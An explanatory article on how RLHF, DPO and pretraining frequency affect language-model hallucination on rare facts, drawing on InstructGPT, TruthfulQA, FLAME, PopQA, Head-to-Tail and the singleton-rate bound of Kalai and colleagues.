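# RLHF and hallucination on rare or niche queries

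## RLHF, hallucination and two kinds of rare query

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the second model. Researchers often credit the method with making language models more truthful, but models trained this way still hallucinate, meaning that they present plausible but false statements as fact. This is a known problem with questions about obscure people, minor court cases and specialist details. How much human feedback can improve answers to such questions depends on how each stage of training handles facts that very few people have written down.

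Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March 1879, appears in encyclopedias, textbooks and many web pages, while a retired schoolteacher's may appear only in her obituary in the local newspaper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and observe that large models seldom err on facts like Einstein's birthday. For a harder case, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for their first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

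### How feedback enters the training

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Whatever the base model has stored about Einstein or the schoolteacher comes from that text, and it stores often-repeated facts far more reliably than rare ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes RLHF as a second stage, which tunes the pretrained model towards outputs that human labelers prefer.

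That second stage has several steps. The best-documented early version is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the base model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so there were many more comparisons than prompts.

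The reward model learns from those pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. To connect rewards with human choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

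Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward matter, so no particular reward value means that an answer is true. If labelers tend to choose a fluent answer with a wrong date over a clumsy one with the right date, the reward model learns to give the fluent answer a higher reward.

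In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in its usual form:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

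In words, this is the expected reward minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model. The symbols are:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT.
- $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$.
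- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and over answers $y$ that the language model itself generates.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.
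- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of drift.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because a model optimized for reward without it can collapse into a few high-scoring responses. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that kept ordinary pretraining text probable, after the RL step lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation.

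Rafailov and colleagues show that the objective has an exact solution, in which the reference model's probability for each answer is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. This matters for rare facts because two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities. If the reward model gives "3 July" and "15 June" the same score for the schoolteacher, an ideal RL step leaves the ratio between their probabilities as it was after the earlier training.

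Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method named in the 2023 paper's title, uses the same human comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the RL loop. It expresses the reward through the language model's probabilities relative to the reference model's, so training with a simple classification loss can optimize the same objective.

### Preference rewards and factuality rewards

Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, which can come from human preferences or from other sources. A factuality reward comes from checking an answer against a reference answer or a source document. The same learning algorithm can use either reward, and one training run can include both. But models learn different things from them, and people often cite evidence for one as though it supported the other.

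In the schoolteacher example, a labeler under RLHF sees two dates and can judge them only by tone, detail and confidence unless she finds the obituary. Under a factuality reward, someone has already recorded the obituary's date, and a checker gives credit only for answers that match it. The factuality reward is a much better signal here, but it exists only for questions whose answers someone has already collected.

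Preferences can carry some information about truth. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to consider whether an answer was truthful. But when criteria conflicted, labelers prioritized helpfulness while producing training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The reward reflected truth to the extent that labelers noticed it and gave it weight.

Kalai and colleagues credit three preference-based methods together with reducing hallucinations: RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model replaces the human rater. The improvements they mention include conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which are widely circulated false claims that a rater has a fair chance of recognising. These results aren't evidence about factuality rewards, nor does a successful experiment with checked answers prove that human preferences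 would have had the same effect. Because "post-training" covers everything after pretraining, the claim that "post-training reduces hallucination" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of training.

### Errors about a text and errors about the world

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. The definition used here, a plausible but false statement presented as fact, is close to that of Kalai and colleagues. They treat hallucinations as one kind of error. A misspelled greeting, for example, is an error but not a hallucination, because it doesn't make a false claim about the world. Other researchers count any statement unsupported by the prompt or the training data, which could include a correct guess.

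For judging feedback, it is more useful to divide hallucinations by where the truth can be looked up. A closed-domain hallucination conflicts with, or adds to, a text the user supplied, as when a summary of a contract includes a clause that the contract lacks. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world, made without such a text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the closed-domain kind has no clear statistical reason to exist, since anyone who can check outputs against the source can filter out the bad ones. Their theory, which derives a minimum rate of hallucination for certain base models, applies to the open-domain kind.

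The same question can be open-domain or closed-domain, depending on the prompt. If the prompt only asks for the schoolteacher's birthday, the question is open-domain, and a wrong date is an open-domain hallucination. If the prompt also includes the obituary, the question becomes closed-domain. The model then has to read the date from the text, and a rater who knows nothing about the family can quickly check whether it did so correctly. How rarely the date appears in the pretraining text then matters much less.

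The hallucination and truthfulness results for InstructGPT, which are early evidence for RLHF, don't test recall of facts that appear only once in the training text. The hallucination rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported measures made-up information on closed-domain tasks such as summarization. They tested truthfulness about the world separately with TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat popular falsehoods.

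(A related pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, does not line up perfectly with these. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, and their example is a wrong count of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". There the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, but no passage states it.)

### Rare in the text, missing from the feedback

"Niche" can mean two things. A query is rare, in the sense used from here on, if it asks about a fact that seldom appears in the pretraining text. A topic is uncovered if the feedback data contains no prompts about it, however often it appears in the pretraining text. These come apart in both directions, as four invented cases show:

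| | Feedback data covers the topic | Feedback data does not cover the topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact common in pretraining text** | Einstein's birthday, where labelers have judged many biographical answers | How to reverse a list in Python, where labelers have seen no programming prompts |
| **Fact rare in pretraining text** | The schoolteacher's birthday, with the same biographical prompts | The holding of a little-cited appeal ruling, where labelers have seen no legal prompts |

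For the Python question, the base model has probably seen the answer thousands of times, and feedback on other subjects may be enough to make it give that answer clearly. InstructGPT offers some support for this. Its feedback data was over 96% English and contained very little code, yet the model could summarize code, answer questions about it and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that the notion of following instructions generalizes. The result is encouraging, although it doesn't directly test topics with no feedback at all, since the data included some code and some text in other languages.

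In the schoolteacher's case, by contrast, labelers may have judged plenty of biographies, and the model may have learned from them that a good biographical answer gives a full name and a precise date in a confident sentence, but that doesn't teach it her date. Practice with the form could even make a wrong answer more convincing. The feedback could also help, if labelers consistently preferred an honest "I don't know". The effect depends on which answers the labelers preferred, not just on how many biographical prompts they saw. For the appeal ruling, the model lacks the fact and has also had no feedback on how to handle legal questions it can't answer.

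Feedback data also covers only a small fraction of the things people ask. Open question answering made up 12.4% of the prompts that customers contributed to InstructGPT's comparison data. If that share held for all 33,000 prompts, only about 4,000 were open questions. Ouyang and colleagues also removed training prompts containing personally identifiable information, to keep the models from learning customers' sensitive details. This sensible precaution would presumably remove many questions about the birthdays of private individuals. So a feedback set can cover "people" as a topic and still include almost no questions about anyone like the schoolteacher.

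### Three ways to count wrong answers

Whether training has helped depends on whether one measures accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, or the error rate, the share that it answers wrongly. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also abstain by declining to answer or responding "I don't know".

The third measure, the hallucination rate, comes from a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 specialist questions to each model, without search or other tools, and instructed it that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. A grading model then sorted the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 in the units requested; "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and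 a statement of uncertainty is not attempted. With $i$ incorrect answers, $p$ partial answers and $a$ abstentions,

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it leaves out correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the 2026 revision of the benchmark, keeps the same definition.

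Consider two imaginary models, each facing 100 questions and giving no partial answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% | 15% | 27% |

Model A scores five points higher than model B on accuracy, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks A first. But A gives 40 wrong answers, compared with 15 for B, and 75% of the answers B gives are right, compared with about 56% for A. Someone who can't check the answers would usually be better off with B.

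Real models have differed in much the same way. Jackson and colleagues reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) tied on accuracy at 39% in the 2025 tests, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. That works out to wrong answers on about 39% of all questions for Grok 4 and about 49% for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis has since changed how it counts the benchmark in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate as separate components, with accuracy weighted twice as heavily. Model B would beat model A under that weighting too.

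The hallucination rate can rise even as a model improves. Suppose further training takes model A to 60 right answers, 35 wrong answers and 5 abstentions. It now gets more questions right and fewer wrong, yet its hallucination rate has risen from 80% to 87.5%, because the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly has fallen proportionally more than the number of wrong answers.

The hallucination rate, which is the share of responses that are wrong among those that are either wrong or abstentions, differs most from the error rate on easy questions. On 100 questions like Einstein's birthday, a model might get 98 right and 2 wrong, for an error rate of 2% and a hallucination rate of 100%. On 100 questions like the schoolteacher's, it might get 2 right and 78 wrong and abstain on 20, for an error rate of 78% and a hallucination rate of about 80%. The hallucination rate alone would suggest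 that the model does worse on questions like Einstein's birthday.

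## What human feedback did to average error rates

The ideal test of how preference training affects hallucination would put the same questions to a model just before and just after that training. Not all of the best-known results come from such a test. Comparing a finished chat model with its base model combines the effects of SFT and RLHF, and comparing it with an older product also includes the effects of everything else that changed. The results are for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, released between 2020 and 2023, so they don't describe current systems.

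### InstructGPT made up less than GPT-3 but more than the SFT model

Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on closed-domain tasks by having labelers mark whether each output contained information missing from the source text. The prompts came from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. Labelers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's, pooled over models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. People who cite InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination usually mean these figures.

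But InstructGPT had gone through SFT as well as RLHF, and the 41% describes a model that had gone through neither. The paper shows the SFT model only as a bar in a chart, without a number. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced the models, gives a figure for all three:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Hallucinations on customer prompts |
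|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 41.4% |
| SFT model | Imitation of labelers' answers | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | Imitation, then RLHF | 17.2% |

The post and the paper give the same figure for GPT-3 but different figures for InstructGPT (17.2% in the post and 21% in the paper). The gap has no obvious explanation, but the three models rank in the same order with either figure.

According to the post's figures, SFT removed about four fifths of GPT-3's hallucinations, and RLHF then more than doubled what was left. The full procedure still cut hallucination by more than half compared with GPT-3, which is the comparison that matters to a customer choosing between the two products. The SFT model is the right baseline for judging whether learning from preferences makes a model more truthful, and that comparison counts against RLHF here.

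Both comparisons warrant some caution. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity. Some of its 41% may therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions more than a tendency to invent facts. Ouyang and colleagues also note that the test prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models.

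The SFT model's 7.8% may also partly reflect shorter summaries, which leave less room for error. In separate tests of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic and the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been writing very short or degenerate responses. Across customer prompts, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest SFT model 73% of the time.

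Closed-domain tasks were also a small part of what customers wanted, with summarization making up 4.2% of the prompts in the comparison data and closed question answering 2.6%. The paper gives some examples of failure on open questions, using prompts the researchers picked to be revealing. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added that there is no hard scientific evidence for this. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model goes along with false premises because few of its training prompts contained any. If they are right, a gap in the feedback data caused this hallucination.

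### TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions

The standard early evidence on truthfulness about the world is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), and what it measures matters for rare facts. *TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. A model that imitates web text will have seen people repeat such claims, so good imitation can produce a false answer.

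The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most other language tasks. Lin, Hilton and Evans expected this reversal if models learn the false answers from their training text, and they suggested that training on some objective other than imitation would help more than making models larger.

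RLHF is such an objective, and it helped. The questions are short, so a program can grade the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues report two scores: the share of answers that are true, and the share that are both true and informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, which were given six example questions and answers first. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

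| Model | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| SFT model | 51.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

On TruthfulQA, SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the gain came from uninformative answers. RLHF raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 27% to 69%. RLHF therefore compares well with both the pretrained model and the SFT model on this benchmark, unlike on closed-domain tasks.

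The size of the gain is less certain. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic TruthfulQA scores overstated the improvement, and they describe the gains in human ratings as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the SFT model gave false answers to about 15% of the questions and InstructGPT to 39%. InstructGPT's higher rate probably comes less from the human preferences than from an extra training term for pretraining text, which the researchers had added to protect scores on other tests. A variant that went through RLHF without that term gave false answers to under 6%.

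A gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence of improvement on rare facts, because the benchmark's questions concern claims that many people have written about. A large model was probably trained on both the coughing myth and its correction, so RLHF can shift probability from one answer to the other. RLHF can't do that for the schoolteacher's birthday if the model hasn't reliably learned the date. An instruction to admit uncertainty could still help in both cases, but TruthfulQA doesn't test whether it would help with questions about people like her.

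### GPT-4's factuality and its exam scores

OpenAI reports in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that post-training improved GPT-4's performance on measures of factuality. OpenAI didn't disclose the training method or how it built the dataset, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from SFT, RLHF or any other part of post-training.

In the same report, OpenAI gave the base model and the RLHF model multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams, and the two did equally well on average. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF doesn't significantly affect it.

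These two findings are compatible. A model can become more factual without knowing more, for instance by choosing the accurate claim over the popular one or by declining to answer. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for either. Because they include the right answer, they also can't show whether a model would invent a date or a court ruling when writing an answer from scratch. The exam result does suggest that RLHF neither added nor destroyed much knowledge, at least on average and for material that examiners consider worth testing.

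### Longer answers with more false statements

The evidence is less favourable for free writing, where invented details are most common. *FLAME*, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024), followed Llama 2, an open model from Meta, through both stages of training and counted the true and false statements in its answers. The main test asked for biographies of 183 people and scored them with FActScore, which splits an answer into short factual claims and gives the percentage that a checker finds correct. The score covers only claims the model makes, so omissions don't lower it. The original version of FActScore penalises answers with fewer than ten facts, but *FLAME* left that penalty out.

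The standard training had two steps:

- In SFT, the 70-billion-parameter model imitated the best human-written answers to 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public dataset.
- In preference training, the researchers used DPO as a substitute for RL. The SFT model itself rated its answers to about 20,000 further instructions, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs.

The second step used AI feedback instead of human raters, so it is evidence about RLHF only to the extent that human raters share the model's preferences, such as favoring long answers.

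The researchers also built a factuality-aware version of each step, and tested Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat model, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, introduced alongside the base model. The counts are averages per biography:

| Model | FActScore | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
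| Standard SFT, then standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then factuality-aware DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Standard training made the biographies both more informative and less reliable. The number of correct facts rose by about 60% over the two steps, while the number of false ones rose to 2.6 times its starting level. Most of the fall in the score came from SFT, which cost 8.4 points, compared with 2.4 for DPO. That is roughly the opposite of InstructGPT's closed-domain result, in which SFT did the good and RLHF the harm. (The base model did have the advantage of seeing five example biographies first, so the fall at the SFT step isn't purely an effect of training.)

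On two other sets of factual requests, DPO had mixed effects on the share of correct claims, which rose by 3.0 points on one set, drawn from a general test of instruction following, and fell by 1.5 on the other. The number of false claims per answer rose on both, as it had for biographies. DPO made the answers longer, by 22% for biographies, and a longer answer can contain more false claims even when a larger share of its claims are correct. In a comparison on general instructions, the DPO model beat the SFT model 73% of the time.

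### Why accurate training answers made the model less accurate

Lin, Gao and colleagues explain each step separately. They attribute the DPO result to a reward that favoured long, detailed answers and took too little account of whether the details were true. For SFT, they argue that human-written answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, and that imitating such answers trains it to state things it hasn't learned.

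A pilot study had tested the second idea with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The base model's biographies scored 39.1, and adding a search tool that fetched relevant documents raised the score to 55.4. The researchers then had two sets of biographies to train on, one much more accurate than the other.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | FActScore | False facts per biography |
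|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT on the search-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| DPO preferring its own more accurate biographies to its less accurate ones | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring search-assisted biographies to its own | 23.5 | 34.9 |

The model trained on more accurate data was less accurate, and with DPO the difference was very large. Both DPO runs rewarded the more factual biography, but they differed in whether the model could have written the preferred one from information it had already stored. The researchers think the search-assisted biographies probably taught the model to output unfamiliar information, which it had to make up at test time without the search tool.

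A conscientious labeler might find the schoolteacher's obituary and write the correct date into an example answer. The example is true and, by the usual standards, excellent training data. But a model that has no memory of the date can learn from it that questions about obscure people call for exact dates, and answer the next such question the same way. This suggests that hiring better-informed people to write example answers could make hallucination worse, unless the training also accounts for what the model knows. The pilot covers only one small model and one task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

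### What the factuality-aware version changed

*FLAME* bases its remedy on the pilot. The SFT model first separates instructions that need a factual answer (a brief history of coffee) from those that don't (a story about a pig who goes to the moon). The researchers keep the human answers for the non-factual instructions. For each factual one, they replace the human answer with ten answers sampled from the base model. They prompt the base model with five similar instructions and their human answers as a guide to style, so that the training answers follow a human format but take their facts from the model's own memory.

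At the DPO stage, the researchers keep the ordinary preference pairs and add new pairs for factual instructions. For each of these instructions, a checker breaks four sampled answers into claims, compares the claims with retrieved documents, and computes the percentage of each answer's claims that are correct. The answer with the highest percentage becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. The method thus combines a preference reward with a factuality reward in the sense used earlier.

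The resulting model scored 47.9 on biographies, 5.6 points above standard training, and gained 7.1 and 6.0 points on the two other sets of factual requests. It won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model on general instructions, so the gain in accuracy came with no measurable loss of helpfulness.

Changing only the SFT examples and then applying standard DPO raised the biography score from 42.3 to 46.3. Adding the factuality pairs raised it to 47.9, so most of the improvement on biographies came from the SFT change, which stopped training the model on facts it lacked. On the other two sets, the factuality pairs contributed more than the SFT change.

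Preference training on factuality pairs alone raised the standard SFT model's biography score from 44.7 to 47.1, while the same algorithm with ordinary pairs lowered it to 42.3. But the model trained only on factuality pairs won just 40.8% of comparisons with the standard model on general instructions, which helps explain why a developer might hesitate to use factuality pairs alone.

None of the trained versions beat the base model's score of 53.1 on biographies. Lin, Gao and colleagues attribute this to a possible "alignment tax", a loss of accuracy on knowledge tests that comes with training a model to follow instructions. The factuality-aware model seems to have improved partly by writing less about subjects it had learned less about. For the little-known Marianne McAndrew, for example, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the factuality-aware model wrote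 a shorter one. For Ji Sung, whose name is common in the training text, every version of the model wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography.

### Llama-2-Chat on both kinds of test

Llama-2-Chat, the only model in that study trained with RLHF proper, wrote the least accurate biographies. Two thirds of its claims were false, or nearly 44 per biography. It was also the most popular model, beating the standard DPO model on 66% of general instructions. Meta trained it on proprietary data, and the study has no checkpoint from just before RLHF, so these results can't show how much of the increase in errors came from RLHF and how much from SFT.

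Two tests of truthfulness can give very different results. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama-2-Chat had the highest score under each of three scoring rules. Under the first rule it scored 32.2%, against 30.8% for the standard SFT model and 30.5% after standard DPO. Lin, Gao and colleagues don't regard the differences between models as significant, and they suggest that the test is insensitive because it uses short answers while their training mainly affected long ones. The subject matter could also matter, since recognising a popular myth and recalling the details of someone's career draw on different knowledge. Either way, a developer who checked only TruthfulQA would have had no warning of the problem with the biographies.

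## Why rare facts are poorly learned in pretraining

Even before instruction tuning, almost half of Llama 2's claims about people were false in biography tests by Lin, Gao and colleagues. Other researchers have compared models' answers with the pretraining text and found that accuracy falls steeply as facts become rarer.

### Accuracy rises with the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They tested BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of base models with public pretraining text, on two sets of general-knowledge questions. On one set, TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) answered 25% of questions correctly when there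 were about 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. These models had received no human feedback, so RLHF can't be the cause of the low scores.

The counts of relevant documents are rough. The researchers checked one such document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. A question with ten documents counted as relevant may therefore have only three or four that answer it.

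Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a standard web corpus and once on that corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy. Accuracy changed little on questions with few documents, because the original model also did poorly on those.

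### Popular and obscure subjects

Counting documents takes a lot of computation, and many developers keep their pretraining text private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views instead. Its benchmark, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. A much larger GPT-3 model scored 19% on those questions and 35% across all the questions.

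Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, and it hardly depended on popularity. Mallen and colleagues think that models often answer these questions using clues in the name, which isn't possible for questions about birthdays.

The two studies found different effects of model size. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare facts too, but their rare group included questions with up to 100 relevant documents, so those facts may have been less obscure than Mallen's. Neither study suggests that size alone would have been enough. By extending the BLOOM trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on their rare questions would take over $10^{18}$ parameters. Their introduction gives $10^{15}$, still more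 than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, but neither size was close to feasible.

In a third benchmark from this period, *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) also recorded when models declined to answer. They wrote roughly 18,000 questions and instructed 16 models to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident. They ranked the subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. In the film data, for example, the most popular group (the head) has 767 titles, the middle group (the torso) has 4,113 and the least popular group (the tail) has over 7.5 million.

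| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 no answer | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong | Llama 2 no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head** | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| **Torso** | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| **Tail** | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Sun and colleagues' hallucination rate is the error rate used here, except that it also counts partly wrong answers. GPT-4's error rate was lowest on the tail only because it declined to answer so often. When it answered, it was right 54% of the time on the tail and 63% on the head. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 declined about equally often in every group, so its error rate rose as its knowledge decreased. Sun and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explain why models behave so differently when uncertain.

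A subject's popularity only roughly indicates how often a particular fact about it appears in the training data. Even a famous film may have details that few people have written down. GPT-4 answered only 46% of questions correctly even on the most popular tenth of the head subjects.

### Measurements from 2026

More recent studies show the same pattern. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a small model trained on public data, was more than twice as accurate when over 50 pretraining documents contained the answer as when only one to five did. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy also depends on how often a given form of a name appears, although the overall frequency of the person or thing generally matters more. So if the schoolteacher's obituary uses her maiden name, a question that uses her married name may be even harder to answer.

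*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined subjects that appear exactly once in the pretraining text. It used OLMo 2-Instruct, a family of models whose pretraining text is fully public, and multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would score 25%.

| Model size | Frequent subjects | Subjects that appear once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
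| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Larger models did better on both groups, and the gap narrowed from 33 points to 24. The questions were multiple-choice, so these scores probably overstate what the models could recall unaided. The count includes only exact matches of the name, so it can miss other mentions of the same subject. These models had also gone through post-training, so the gap doesn't reflect pretraining alone.

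Ye and colleagues argue that the models store many rare facts but fail to retrieve them. They trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. For subjects that appear once, the classifier scored 84% on the smallest model, which answered only 54% of the questions correctly. If they are right, later training might help models retrieve some rare facts without teaching them those facts. But the two percentages measure different things, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and detecting that an answer is wrong doesn't prove that the model has stored the right one.

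### Why a good base model should make up facts

Pretraining text, however large, leaves out most people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-trained base model can be expected to make up such facts at a rate that depends on its training data. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to cover prompts and abstention.

Their arbitrary-facts model is a simplified world in which facts follow no pattern. Each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to all other prompts. Learning a million other people's birthdays would therefore not help a language model predict the schoolteacher's. The training text always gives either the correct answer or "I don't know".

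The proof uses the singleton rate, the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data contains 1,000 birthday statements, of which 800 are about 50 famous people and 200 are about private individuals, one for each of 200 people. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, even though 80% of the people appear only once.

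This rate can be used to estimate how much is missing from the data, a method known as Good–Turing estimation that goes back to Alan Turing. A statement picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of being about one of the private individuals, whom the other 999 statements don't mention. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new statements from the same source should be about people who aren't in the data.

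If users ask about people in the same proportions, about 20% of prompts will name someone the model has never seen. For these people, a calibrated base model replies with a date roughly as often as the training text would, and nearly all of those replies are false because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The schoolteacher, with her single obituary, is one of the singletons. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many other people are missing from the training data altogether. The theorem doesn't imply that the model will get her birthday wrong, since a model with a perfect memory could learn it from the obituary.

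Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper makes this precise. In the arbitrary-facts model, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model answers wrongly, for prompts drawn in the same proportions as those in the training data.
- $s$ is the singleton rate.
- $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a prompt, taken from whichever prompt has the fewest. For birthdays it is 364, so $2/m$ is about half a percentage point. It becomes large when there are few wrong answers to choose from.
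- $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term allows for chance in which examples the training data happens to contain. It is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It compares the share of the model's own answers that it considers more than 1/364 likely with the share of training answers that it considers more than 1/364 likely. The difference between these shares is $\delta$.

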